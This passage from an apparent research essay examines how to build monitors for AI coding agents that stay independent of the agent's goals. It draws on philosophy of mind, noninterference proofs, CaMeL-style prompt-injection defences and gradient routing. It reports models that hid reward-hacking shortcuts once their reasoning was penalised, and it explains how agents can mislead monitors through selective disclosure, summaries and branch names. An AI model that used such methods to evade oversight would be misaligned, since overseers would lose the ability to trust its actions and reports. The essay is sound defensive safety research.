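Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison matters because reasoning can stop matching behaviour for other reasons. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem, after researchers added a penalty for straying too far from the original model's outputs.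 Google has good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, though it comes from two small runs not designed as an experiment.

The result was partly foreseeable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had reported that rewarding agents for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning improved them at first, but that too much of this training taught them to hide their intentions.

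Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why. That policy removes the direct pressure, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that indirect pressure remains. Suppose an agent earns an extra reward B by breaking a safety rule, a monitor catches the violation with probability p, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

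B > pF

With B = 2, F = 10 and p = 0.3, the expected penalty of 3 exceeds the benefit of 2, so the agent does better by following the rule. If it starts breaking the rule in ways that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the expected penalty falls to 1, which is less than the benefit, so breaking the rule becomes the better choice. Training can therefore reinforce violations that the monitor tends to miss. It also reinforces whatever reasoning led to them, including excuses, even if no one scores that reasoning.

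Baum thinks a better monitor would help but would not solve the problem, because further training could again make the agent better at avoiding detection. Under the inequality, developers can make every violation unprofitable by raising the penalty or the detection rate, provided the monitor catches each kind of violation often enough. But if even one kind has a low detection rate, training may find it.

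### Keeping monitoring apart from training

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring a model during training but suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor as a training signal, since the model might hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In related advice on safeguards against human misuse, they recommend that the people who test a safeguard by attacking it work separately from those who build it, which reduces the risk that both overlook the same weakness.

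This advice is meant to keep monitoring and training uncorrelated, so that success in training does not depend on what the monitor misses. The drawback is that developers who follow it give up the chance to train on the misbehaviour a monitor catches, which is exactly what they want to correct. OpenAI's early gains suggest that using the monitor's verdicts in training can sometimes help.

One compromise is to train the model against one monitor and keep another in reserve. This works less well if the two monitors make similar mistakes, because training may leave the model with only the violations that the first monitor misses, and the reserve monitor will tend to miss those too. If both monitors were fine-tuned from the same base model, training against the first could make the reserve monitor less effective, even though its verdicts were never used in training.

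Developers also use monitors to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that they save during training. The verdicts then affect which model they release, but the pressure is usually much weaker than when developers train on verdicts. Choosing one of ten checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the monitor, and training on verdicts may convey thousands of times as much. Training also adjusts the weights in response to the verdicts, whereas choosing a checkpoint can only favour behaviour that training has already produced.

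The risk grows if a developer keeps retraining until the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose that of every 100 training runs, 90 produce a model with faults that the monitor detects, five produce a sound model, and five produce a model with faults that the monitor can't detect. Ten models will pass, and half of them will be faulty, even though only one run in 20 produces a model with undetectable faults.

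## Can a monitor know enough to judge harm and still be encapsulated?

Isolating a monitor is of little use if the monitor then lacks the information needed to judge harm. Suppose a coding agent asks to force-push to a shared repository. The command replaces the server's copy of a branch with the agent's copy, so any work by colleagues that the agent's copy lacks disappears from the branch. Whether this does harm depends on whether a colleague has added anything and whether the user wanted the old version gone, but also on facts nobody would think to list beforehand. For example, if the old version contains a password someone published by accident, overwriting it may be responsible.

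Fodor had an argument which implies that no encapsulated system could make this kind of judgement well.

### Fodor's argument about belief

Fodor held that perception and speech parsing are encapsulated, but that the central systems that form beliefs are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based this on two properties that he thought ordinary belief shares with scientific theory.

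Belief formation is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else they are trying to find out. Fodor wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", if someone can think of a way to connect them. In the force-push case, a colleague's holiday makes it less likely that they changed the branch this week, even though the holiday has nothing to do with version control.

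Belief formation is also what Fodor called Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How strongly evidence supports a belief depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for instance on how many would have to change to accommodate the new one and how simple the resulting set would be. An agent might force-push, switch off a backup and shorten how long a server keeps its logs, and give a plausible reason for each. A monitor would detect the problem only by comparing explanations for all three actions together.

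A system that works like this must be able to draw on everything the person believes, which an encapsulated system cannot do, so Fodor concluded that central systems are not modular. The Encyclopedia describes the argument as hard to resist, because it requires everyday belief to be only fairly far-reaching, rather than as far-reaching as science.

Applied to monitors, the argument runs:

1. Judging harm is open-ended, because almost any fact may turn out to matter.
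2. Open-ended judgement requires wide access to information.
3. An encapsulated system does not have wide access to information.
4. Therefore, a monitor that judges harm well is not encapsulated.

If this is sound, a developer must choose between a monitor that misses harm through ignorance and one that the agent's goals can reach.

### Harms that a fixed rule can catch

A monitor can judge some harms from a limited set of facts. Git, the program that most software teams use to manage versions of their code, has a cautious form of force-push that goes ahead only if the server's branch still matches what the user's computer last recorded. Facts about holidays or passwords can't change the result of that comparison. A company can also set its server to refuse every force-push to its main branch.

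Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, count a process as modular if researchers can list the kinds of information it responds to, however varied these are. For example, a square that moves at a steady speed across black and white stripes seems to slow down when its front edge contrasts weakly with the background. The visual system therefore uses contrast to judge motion, but researchers can still list the kinds of information it uses. They could not do so for open-ended processes such as reasoning by analogy, which may draw on anything. By this criterion, a rule that combines the branch's name, the server's latest version and the agent's permissions is modular even though it uses several kinds of information.

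An agent can't argue its way past a fixed rule, but fixed rules block some harmless actions and allow some harmful ones. The company's rule would also block a push that removes a leaked password. Git's cautious version allows a push that discards a colleague's changes if the agent has already downloaded them, because the computer's record then matches the server again.

Neither rule can determine whether the user agreed to the overwrite. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the deciding question was whether the user had consented. Rules can do part of a monitor's work, but the rest is open-ended in Fodor's sense.

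### Having access and using it

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan, so he needs a weaker notion of encapsulation than Fodor's. He distinguishes narrow-scope encapsulation, where a system can use no outside information while it works, from wide-scope encapsulation, where it can use some but not all. For example, he expects the system that interprets other people's behaviour to query many other systems.

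A monitor of this kind might consult the repository server and the staff calendar but have no access to the agent's reasoning. Those two sources would be enough for it to judge many force-pushes well. But a developer gets no assurance from the label "wide-scope encapsulated", because it doesn't specify which sources the monitor can't use. The label would apply equally to a monitor that read all the agent's reasoning but had no access to the calendar.

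According to the Encyclopedia, Carruthers argued that a system with access to everything would have too much to search. Samuels replied that a system can have unlimited access to a database without reading all of it. A monitor might likewise be able to look up any fact about a project but consult only three for a particular command.

This makes wide access more practical but no safer. A monitor that seldom requests an explanation from the agent can still be persuaded whenever it does. It will probably request one in the hardest cases, where an explanation has the most effect.

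People may also judge harm with less access to what they know than Fodor supposed. Jenkin, in *Encapsulated Failures*, holds that the human mind is divided into encapsulated fragments, in belief as well as in perception. If so, people form most of their beliefs without using everything they know, though they may make mistakes when the fact they need is in another fragment.

### A large store of its own

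The weakest premise is that an encapsulated system lacks wide access to information. This is plausible for a module in a human mind, because most of what the person knows lies outside the module. But a monitor and an agent are separate systems, and each can have its own large store of knowledge. An accountant auditing a company can use years of accounting knowledge without sharing the finance director's beliefs or wishes. The auditor's reasoning is isotropic in the sense that it can draw on anything the auditor knows.

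"Wide access" therefore has two meanings in the argument. It can mean access to a lot of information, which open-ended judgement requires, or access to the agent's information, which encapsulation from the agent rules out except for what the monitor receives as input. A monitor can meet both conditions if it has its own weights and enough information from sources other than the agent.

A store can't hold everything, though. Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, stresses that a module's store is fixed, while its inputs keep changing. A monitor's weights can hold general knowledge of Git, programmers' habits and the usual ways to lose data, but not the fact that a colleague updated the branch at nine o'clock this morning. That fact has to reach the monitor from outside, so it matters who supplies it.

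### Influence within limits

Several philosophers have looked for positions between complete encapsulation and none. Green (2023), in *The Perception–Cognition Border*, defends the "dimension restriction hypothesis", on which each perceptual process can use only a fixed set of variables. Beliefs and expectations may change the values of those variables but can't add new ones. For example, the visual system may work out an object's real size from its distance and the size of its image on the retina. A person's expectations might alter the value for distance, but they couldn't make this process use the object's hue.

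Green thinks that ordinary reasoning has no such limits. People can use the same procedure to choose a restaurant or a university, with whatever criteria seem relevant. *Perception needs modular stimulus-control* (2023) objects that the hypothesis wrongly classifies processes that use knowledge of grammar as perceptual. The objection may be right, but it is encouraging for monitors because it suggests that non-perceptual systems can have the same restriction.

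A developer could imitate Green's restriction by having the monitor answer a fixed set of questions about each force-push, such as whether it would discard a colleague's work, and then combine the answers by a fixed rule. The agent might influence an answer, but it couldn't add a new consideration, such as how urgent the job is. This works only if the monitor bases each answer on its own limited input. If a language model reads the whole transcript before answering, the job's urgency may affect every answer.

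The restriction also leaves two gaps. First, one false value may be enough to get a harmful push approved. Second, Green allows beliefs to affect which processes run. For example, someone who learns that a drawing of a rat can also be seen as a man's face attends to its face-like features, and the processes for recognising faces take over. An agent's choice of command could similarly determine which of a monitor's checks run.

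Clarke proposes that beliefs can affect perception between modules while every module stays encapsulated. He discusses an experiment in which people had to find the one empty position in a five-by-five grid of dots. The experimenters showed 12 of the dots first and the other 12 later. When the second set came a tenth of a second after the first, people did poorly. But when it came between 1.5 and 5 seconds later, and people had imagined that the first dots were still there, they found the empty position almost as reliably as if they had seen all 24 dots at once. Clarke suggests that the imagined dots joined the seen ones at a stage between two sets of visual modules, and that the later modules treated both as input without any change to their own stored information.

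Something similar can happen in a monitor where one program summarises the agent's session and a second judges the summary. If the agent wrote that nobody else uses the branch and the summary states this as fact, the judge will treat it like something the first program had checked on the server. Both programs would be encapsulated in Clarke's sense, but the verdict could still be wrong. Clarke acknowledges that worries about circular justification and reliability remain on his view. Those worries matter most for a monitor, so an assurance that each component is encapsulated is of fairly little use unless it also covers what passes between them.

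Attention allows a more limited kind of influence. Quilty-Dunn, who holds that attention leaves encapsulation intact, gives the example of a picture of scattered blotches that contains a Dalmatian. Someone who learns that the dog is there may come to see it, but attention alone can't make them see a firehouse, even though people associate Dalmatians with firehouses.

An agent that only directs a monitor to certain records has the same limit, since it can't make up a record. But it can direct the monitor away from a real one. In the force-push case, that could do as much damage as a lie, because the harm is in work that the monitor might never look at.

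### Reasons to want encapsulation

Fodor thought encapsulation also explained why perception is so fast, since a module has to search only its own store. If he was right, developers would have a second reason to isolate monitors, which have to give a verdict while a user waits.

Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, sees no compelling reason to believe this explanation. Perception faces much harder computational problems than finding information, and these may make the computation needed for access irrelevant. As Green reports the point, the amount of computation a process needs depends mainly on how many variables it has to combine. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, while 20 questions have more than a million. By comparison, making a sorted list a thousand times longer adds only about ten steps to finding a record in it.

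A developer can therefore give a monitor a large database to consult without making it much slower. Pasting the whole database into a language model's context would slow it more, because the model has to process every word. In either case, speed is a poor reason to isolate a monitor from the agent, so the case for isolation has to rest on independence.

Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, present a dilemma for modular theories of the mind. If a theory relaxes encapsulation, they doubt it can keep the benefits of modules. If it keeps encapsulation strict, it conflicts with evidence that beliefs change what people see. In one of their examples, people who adjusted a grey patch to match a racially ambiguous face made it about 16 levels too light, on a scale of 256, when the face had been labelled "White", and about half a level too dark when the same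 face had been labelled "Black". Firestone and Scholl don't accept that any experiment has shown such an effect, so the case against strict encapsulation remains disputed.

The other half concerns modules that may use outside information, and it matters more for monitors. Some people with brain damage can recognise objects but not faces, while others have the reverse problem. Psychologists often infer that separable systems recognise faces and objects. But if a system relies on information from elsewhere, damage elsewhere could produce the same pattern even if a single system did both jobs. Stokes and Bergeron conclude that the more a system relies on others, the less likely it is to be separable from them, and that a theory of modules then explains much less.

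The practical reason to have a monitor is that it is separable from the agent, so it should keep working when the agent goes wrong. If it has to ask the agent what a force-push would overwrite, the agent's faults carry over to the monitor. A developer investigating a wrongly approved push would also struggle to tell whether the monitor had judged badly or had judged well on false information.

The dilemma is less serious for a developer than for someone trying to explain the whole mind, because the monitor only needs to be separable from one system, the agent it checks. A monitor that relies on the repository server will fail when the server does, but such failures don't particularly tend to favour the agent's goal.

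### What the monitor needs to know about a force-push

Most of the facts relevant to a force-push have a source other than the agent:

| What the monitor needs to know | Where it can find out |
|---|---|
| What a force-push does | Its own store |
| Which branch the command would overwrite | The command and the repository's settings |
| Whether the overwrite would discard a colleague's work | The server |
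| Whether another copy of that work exists | Backups, or the colleague |
| Whether the team allows force-pushes to this branch | The server's settings and the team's written rules |
| Whether the user agreed to the overwrite | The user's messages, or the user |
| What the agent read earlier in the session | The software's record of tool outputs |
| Why the agent wants to overwrite the branch | Only the agent |
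| What the agent intends to do next | Only the agent |

Asking the user interrupts their work, and tool outputs may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. But the monitor can use the first seven sources without relying on what the agent says.

The agent's reason for overwriting the branch can matter, for example if it wants to remove a leaked password. The monitor can search the old version for the password, so it can use the agent's explanation to decide where to look without treating it as evidence of what is there. It cannot check the agent's intentions this way. Intentions matter little for deciding whether this push would destroy work without permission, but much more if the push is harmless in itself and prepares for something harmful. The monitor would then have to infer the agent's plan from its actions, or rely on reasoning or activations that the agent produced.

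### Isolation from goals, not from information

Fodor's argument therefore rules out a monitor that is competent despite being ignorant, but it leaves open the possibility of a monitor that is well informed and still independent. A realistic aim is to isolate the monitor from the agent's goals rather than from information in general. The monitor can learn as much as possible about the repository, the team and the user's wishes, as long as the agent's goals don't determine what it learns.

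A critic can reply that the agent's goals come along with any facts it supplies, even if every one of them is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of force-pushes to inactive branches are harmful, because someone still needs the old work. An agent bent on finishing its job mentions the inactivity in every harmful case, where it needs an excuse, but in only a quarter of the harmless ones. Among the pushes where it mentions the inactivity, the share that are harmful is

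0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.31

A monitor that took the statement at face value would put the risk at 10%, when it is about 31%. Checking the statement wouldn't help, because the branch is inactive. The agent's goal influenced the monitor through the agent's choice of when to mention that the branch was inactive.

The monitor can avoid part of this problem by looking up the same facts for every force-push, regardless of what the agent mentions. It would then always know about the inactivity, and also about the colleague's unfinished work, which the agent might have left out.

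But isotropy limits this remedy, because no list can include every fact that might matter. The agent has often spent hours on the job and may be the only one to have noticed something unusual, such as the leaked password. If the monitor ignores the agent's claims, it will block a push that should go ahead. If it checks each claim, it will receive the unlisted facts that favour the push but may never receive those against it.

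## What an encapsulated design would require

A monitor cannot receive every relevant fact and also be isolated from everything the agent chose to mention. But a developer can decide which routes of influence to close. Each route needs its own measures, and together these make eight requirements.

To close the input route:

1. The monitor receives the agent's action, plus facts from other sources, in a fixed format with no room for the agent's arguments.

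To close the shared-processing route:

2. The monitor has its own weights.
3. It works in its own context, not in the conversation where the agent acted.
4. It does not read activations or other internal states that the agent computes.

To close the training route:

5. The monitor's training data and labels come from sources other than the agent.
6. Its base model predates the agent's goal.
7. Its weights stay frozen while it is in use.
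8. Nobody uses its verdicts to train the agent.

Freezing the weights matters because a monitor that kept learning from its cases would be learning from material the agent supplies.

The hardest requirement to confirm is that the base model is independent of the goal. Researchers who plant a goal know when they planted it, but a developer usually doesn't know when a model acquired a goal, or whether it has one. If the goal came from pre-training, the finished base model already has it, and the developer would need one from a different model family.

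A probe cannot meet the shared-processing requirements because it works by reading the agent's activations. A developer may still have good reasons to use one, but should disclose that they have waived these requirements. Otherwise, someone may count the probe's output as independent evidence.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a precise way to state that one part of a system does not influence another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if the first group's use of certain commands never changes what the second group sees. In symbols,

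see(u, w) = see(u, p(w))

where w is the sequence of commands that all users have issued, p(w) is the same sequence with the first group's commands removed, and see(u, w) is what a user u in the second group sees after w.

Suppose that, under a policy, Ann's commands to create, edit or delete a certain file must not interfere with Bob. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to Bob that it doesn't exist, whatever Ann has done since.

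The same idea applies to a program with secret inputs and visible outputs. A program that reads a public number p and a secret number s satisfies noninterference if it prints 2p, because changing s never changes the output, but not if it prints 2p + s.

When the definition is applied to a monitor, the agent takes Ann's place and the monitor's verdict replaces what Bob sees. A monitor would be useless if nothing the agent did could affect its verdict, but the definition can cover some of a user's commands and exempt others. A developer can therefore exempt the agent's actions and require only that its commentary not affect the verdict. The monitor must then be just as likely to block a deletion whether or not the agent has written "the user already agreed to this".

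This is close to the simple definition of isolation given at the start, and stricter than the later condition, which also held the agent's commentary fixed.

Goguen and Meseguer leave out leaks in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. A monitor has a similar gap, because if the agent named a branch "stale-and-approved", the name would reach the monitor as part of a permitted command. A fixed format can reduce this problem by replacing the command's text with a few fields, such as "action: delete" and "target: branch 14".

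Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents with such a channel. One model reads untrusted text and passes a second model only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping agent, the first model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The second model sees the median scores and the number of reviews, and decides what to buy.

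An attacker's instruction hidden in a review cannot reach the second model, because a score can't contain an instruction. In tests on shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs, the success rate of such attacks fell to zero. But a dishonest review can still get a high score, and Jacob and colleagues did not try to prevent that. Similarly, a monitor's form might include the question "Did the user approve? Yes or no", and the agent's argument might persuade the model filling it in to answer "yes" when the user had not.

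### Tracking where information came from

A form is safer if it also records the source of each answer. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for an agent's data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the plan and gives any untrusted text to a second, quarantined model that cannot use tools. The interpreter labels each resulting value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

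Suppose a user asks a system to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague, Julie. The plan is to fetch the applications, summarise them and send the result to Julie. If one application contains a hidden instruction to email the data elsewhere, the quarantined model may read it, but the instruction can't add a step because the plan already exists.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with two models on 16 simulated banking tasks. With the policy checks off, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs, so separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks without the checks. With the checks on, none succeeded in 588 runs, but the checks reduced the number of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them from 66 of 96 to 36.

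*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. The difference may come partly from the choice of tasks. Some banking tasks require an agent to read a bill and pay it, so the agent has to act on untrusted text.

Garby and colleagues' own agent handles such tasks by letting the plan "endorse" a value, which means explicitly marking it as trusted. It completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking sources could not distinguish these payments from normal ones, because the user had authorised the agent to follow the file.

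A monitor could use the same labels and treat the agent as the untrusted source. "User approved: yes" would count only if its label showed that it came from a user message. If the agent reported an approval, the monitor could check the user's messages for it, but the report would not count by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor in which one role reads untrusted content and another gives the verdict. The paper leaves this monitor out of its main comparison, so the monitor's accuracy remains unknown.

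This design may have smaller drawbacks for a monitor than it has for CaMeL. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that planning before reading works poorly for long software projects, because the agent has to keep revising its strategy. A monitor judges a command that already exists, so a developer can more easily set the monitor's questions in advance. The monitor would still have no field for a fact that nobody anticipated.

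Labels also have to survive every handover. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that a group of agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one, because one agent's untrusted data can become part of the instructions that the next agent trusts. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each:

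| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels between agents | 0.0% |

On another benchmark, protecting each agent separately lowered task scores by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average. The benefit varied between models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test could not show any security gain for that model.

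Keeping the labels through the handover would also help the two-stage monitor described earlier, whose judge mistook the agent's claims in a summary for verified facts.

### The reference monitor

Labels and forms are useless if an agent can bypass them. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Operating systems of the time contained more than 100,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check. They confined users' programs to their own parts of memory but usually ran without such limits themselves.

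Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. If a clerk may read a payroll file but not change it, the monitor lets the clerk's program read the file but blocks any attempt to write to it. Anderson set three conditions for the monitor: it must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

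An AI monitor can meet the first condition if the agent has no other way to run commands. Auto mode does not strictly meet it because many actions never reach its classifier.

The second condition carries over only partly. File permissions can stop an agent from editing the monitor's weights, rules or threshold, but a misleading input can produce a wrong verdict without changing any of them.

A monitor with billions of weights cannot meet the third condition, because nobody can analyse it fully or test it on every input. A developer can work around this by giving a small conventional program, or gate, the only permission to run commands, which it uses only when the monitor approves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a gate of this kind, together with a planner that reads untrusted documents and can suggest actions but not carry them out.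 Engineers can verify that the gate never runs a command without approval, but they cannot verify in the same way that the monitor approves the right commands.

### What a proof can cover

Noninterference is easier to apply to the software around a model than to the model itself. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a version of it for programs that call language models. They treat the model as a black box that returns text with certain probabilities, and they assume nothing about what the text says. A result labelled as trusted therefore stays independent of untrusted input, even if the model is unreliable or pursues a goal, unless the program explicitly endorses an untrusted value.

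CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and changes to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable never changes, so CaMeL does not label it as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make information hard to trace.

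The proof allows one exception, which is that untrusted input may affect whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues limit how much this can matter:

distance ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the chances that the program returns nothing for each of two untrusted inputs. The distance is half the sum, over all possible results, of the difference between each result's probabilities under the two inputs. If a monitor failed to answer in 2% of runs with one agent and 4% with another, the distance would be at most 0.03.

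In the earlier example, an agent keeps the computer so busy that its monitor times out. If the gate blocks every command that lacks a verdict, timeouts can stop harmless work but can't let a harmful command through. Small leaks can also add up when a program can retry freely, as Garby and colleagues found with CaMeL's retry loop. The gate should therefore store the verdict on each command instead of requesting a new one each time.

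The proof applies to a model whose behaviour is already fixed, so it doesn't cover influence through slanted training labels. Independence also doesn't make a verdict correct, since a monitor that approved everything would satisfy noninterference.

### Separating moral reasoning from decisions

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, describes a design that replaces part of the learned judgement with explicit rules. A Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses the most useful action within those kinds, and a Guard blocks any action outside them.

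Their example is an AI therapy assistant whose two rules are to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser then adds a rule that foreseeable harm is a reason to report the danger, and ranks this rule above privacy. If the assistant next proposes to call a number, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

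People can read and correct these rules, and training the agent does not change them. The rules themselves therefore meet the training requirements better than a learned monitor could. But something still has to recognise "foreseeable harm" in the patient's words. If a neural network does this, the requirements for data, labels and weights apply to that network.

The design also leaves some hard cases to the agent. If the patient asks the assistant not to intervene, the rule to report harm conflicts with the rule to follow the patient's wishes, and neither outranks the other. Both actions then count as permissible and the agent chooses between them, so its goal could determine the choice. A developer who wanted insulation would have the Guard block the action or ask a person.

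Jahn and colleagues report no measurements of the full design and plan to evaluate it later. GRACE shows how a developer could divide the work, but there is no evidence yet of how well the division performs.

### Confining what training changes

Several of the requirements are expensive because they call for a second model. Gradient routing might make it possible to keep some of the separation within one network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method before Cloud's work on subliminal learning. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing limits each example to chosen parts of the network. In simplified form, the change to a weight w is

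Δw = −η · m · (∂L/∂w)

where ∂L/∂w is how the error L responds to the weight, η sets the size of the step, and m is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 if it may not.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the rest. They then trained another network to redraw the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

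Another experiment came closer to confining a goal. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a simple grid world to reach two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, using a different module for each. When they removed the ghost module, the agent headed for diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data was labeled. By analogy, a developer might route the training that rewards finished clean-ups into one module, and run the monitor on a copy of the network without that module.

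The developer would have to remove the module, because gradient routing only restricts learning, and all parts of the network still work together when it runs. Some learning can also reach the wrong part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the original method lets excluded examples change some weights, and proposes blocking those changes directly at the weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each network had a core that was always active and small modules for particular topics. In a test on children's stories, a model with a topic's module in place performed as well on that topic as an ordinary model given 99% of the full training run. With the module removed, performance on one topic was equivalent to 61% of the full run, compared with 65% for a model that had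 never seen stories on that topic. A single training run replaced five separate ones and used a fifth of the compute.

Roland and colleagues trained modules on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, but they deliberately let the examples for a module also update the core about half the time, so the separation was incomplete. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a stricter version that freezes the shared parts while moving hazardous knowledge into removable ones. Both hazardous and non-hazardous data still train the routers, which choose the parts that process each input.

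Apart from the grid world, these experiments confined knowledge rather than goals. A developer can label documents about virology, but a goal may develop from many ordinary tasks nobody would think to label. Until someone tests these methods on a planted goal, a base model that predates the goal is the safer choice.

### Comparing the four kinds of monitor

The table compares the four ways of building a monitor. "Possible" means the design lets a developer meet the requirement but does not guarantee it. The prompted model is assumed to work in a fresh context.

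| Requirement | Separate classifier | Prompted model | Probe | Trained with the model | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input without arguments | Possible | Possible | No | Possible if it reads text | Accuracy: loses unlisted facts. Upkeep: new fields for new tools |
| Own weights | Yes | Only if it is a different model | Only the final readout | Rarely | Money: a second model to run |
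| Own context | Yes | Yes | No | Possible if it reads text | Money: processes the record again |
| No reading of the agent's states | Yes | Yes | No | Possible if it reads text | Accuracy: misses plans the agent never wrote down |
| Independent data and labels | Possible | Hard to confirm | Possible for the readout | No | Money: human labelling |
| Base model older than the goal | Possible | Only if it is a different or earlier model | No | No | Accuracy: may not know newer tools |
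| Frozen weights | Possible | Possible | Possible for the readout | Only after training | Upkeep: planned retraining as threats change |
| Verdicts kept out of the agent's training | Possible | Possible | Possible | Often no | Accuracy: the agent may keep faults that training could correct |

Only a separate classifier can meet every requirement without relying on another developer's account of how it trained a model. The classifier must not start from a copy of the agent or train on labels the agent produced. A prompted model from another company may also meet the requirements, but the developer using it usually can't inspect its training data.

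A probe is cheap for the same reason that it fails the shared-processing requirements, which is that it reuses the agent's computation.

### When an insulated monitor is too weak

A monitor that met all eight requirements might not understand the agent well enough. It couldn't read the agent's reasoning or activations, it might come from an older model, and its weights would stay fixed while agents improved. If an agent wrote a long script using unfamiliar software, the monitor might not realise that the script deleted shared files.

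A developer can partly solve this by making actions easier to judge. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents write programs in a restricted form. Before a program runs, a compiler rejects it if it could send classified data somewhere it shouldn't go. This check requires no information about the agent's goal. A gate could require similarly simple programs for dangerous operations, but this would prevent agents from doing some useful work.

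The developer can also add a second monitor that isn't insulated, such as a probe. Under the earlier rule that neither monitor may overturn the other's block,

P(both miss) ≤ P(the insulated monitor misses)

Suppose the insulated monitor misses 30% of harmful commands and a second normally misses 10%. Together they miss at most 10%, and fewer if they make different mistakes. If the agent's goal completely corrupted the second monitor, the pair would still miss no more than 30%. But if one monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands and the other 2%, together they can block up to 3%.

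This limit is least useful for scripts too complex for the insulated monitor, where the objection is most serious. The monitor's miss rate on those scripts might be 80%, so the limit would guarantee very little. The monitor could instead block any script it cannot interpret and refer it to a person, which would be safer but would slow down the most capable agents most often.

The limit also holds only if the insulated monitor checks every action, not just those a probe has flagged. A developer who can't run the insulated monitor on everything could use a fixed rule to send it the actions that are hardest to undo, such as deletions and force-pushes, but the guarantee would then cover only those actions.

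## How insulation could be tested

A developer can check most of these requirements by looking at how the monitor was built. When a design leaves out some of them, as a probe does, only an experiment can show whether a goal passes from the model to the monitor.

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model. The experimenter trains one copy to finish clean-ups whatever the consequences, and trains the other, the matched copy, for the same amount on similar coding tasks without that goal. The experimenter then builds the same kind of monitor from each copy, or beside it if the monitor is a probe, and has both monitors judge the same saved commands. Some commands are harmful clean-ups, such as deleting a colleague's branch. Others do harm unrelated to clean-ups, such as sending the user's passwords to an unknown website.

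The pattern of misses points to the cause. With invented figures, the false-negative rates might be:

| Cause | Harmful clean-ups: goal copy's monitor | Harmful clean-ups: matched copy's monitor | Other harmful commands: goal copy's monitor | Other harmful commands: matched copy's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Influence from the goal | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
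| General damage from training | 12% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Shared blind spot | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

A single number separates influence from the rest:

E = (r₁ − r₀) − (u₁ − u₀)

Here r is the miss rate on commands relevant to the goal, and u is the miss rate on unrelated commands. Subscript 1 marks the goal copy's monitor, and subscript 0 marks the matched copy's monitor. E is 6 percentage points in the table's second row and zero in the others. Shared errors of the kind Gorbett and colleagues measured cancel out because both monitors make them.

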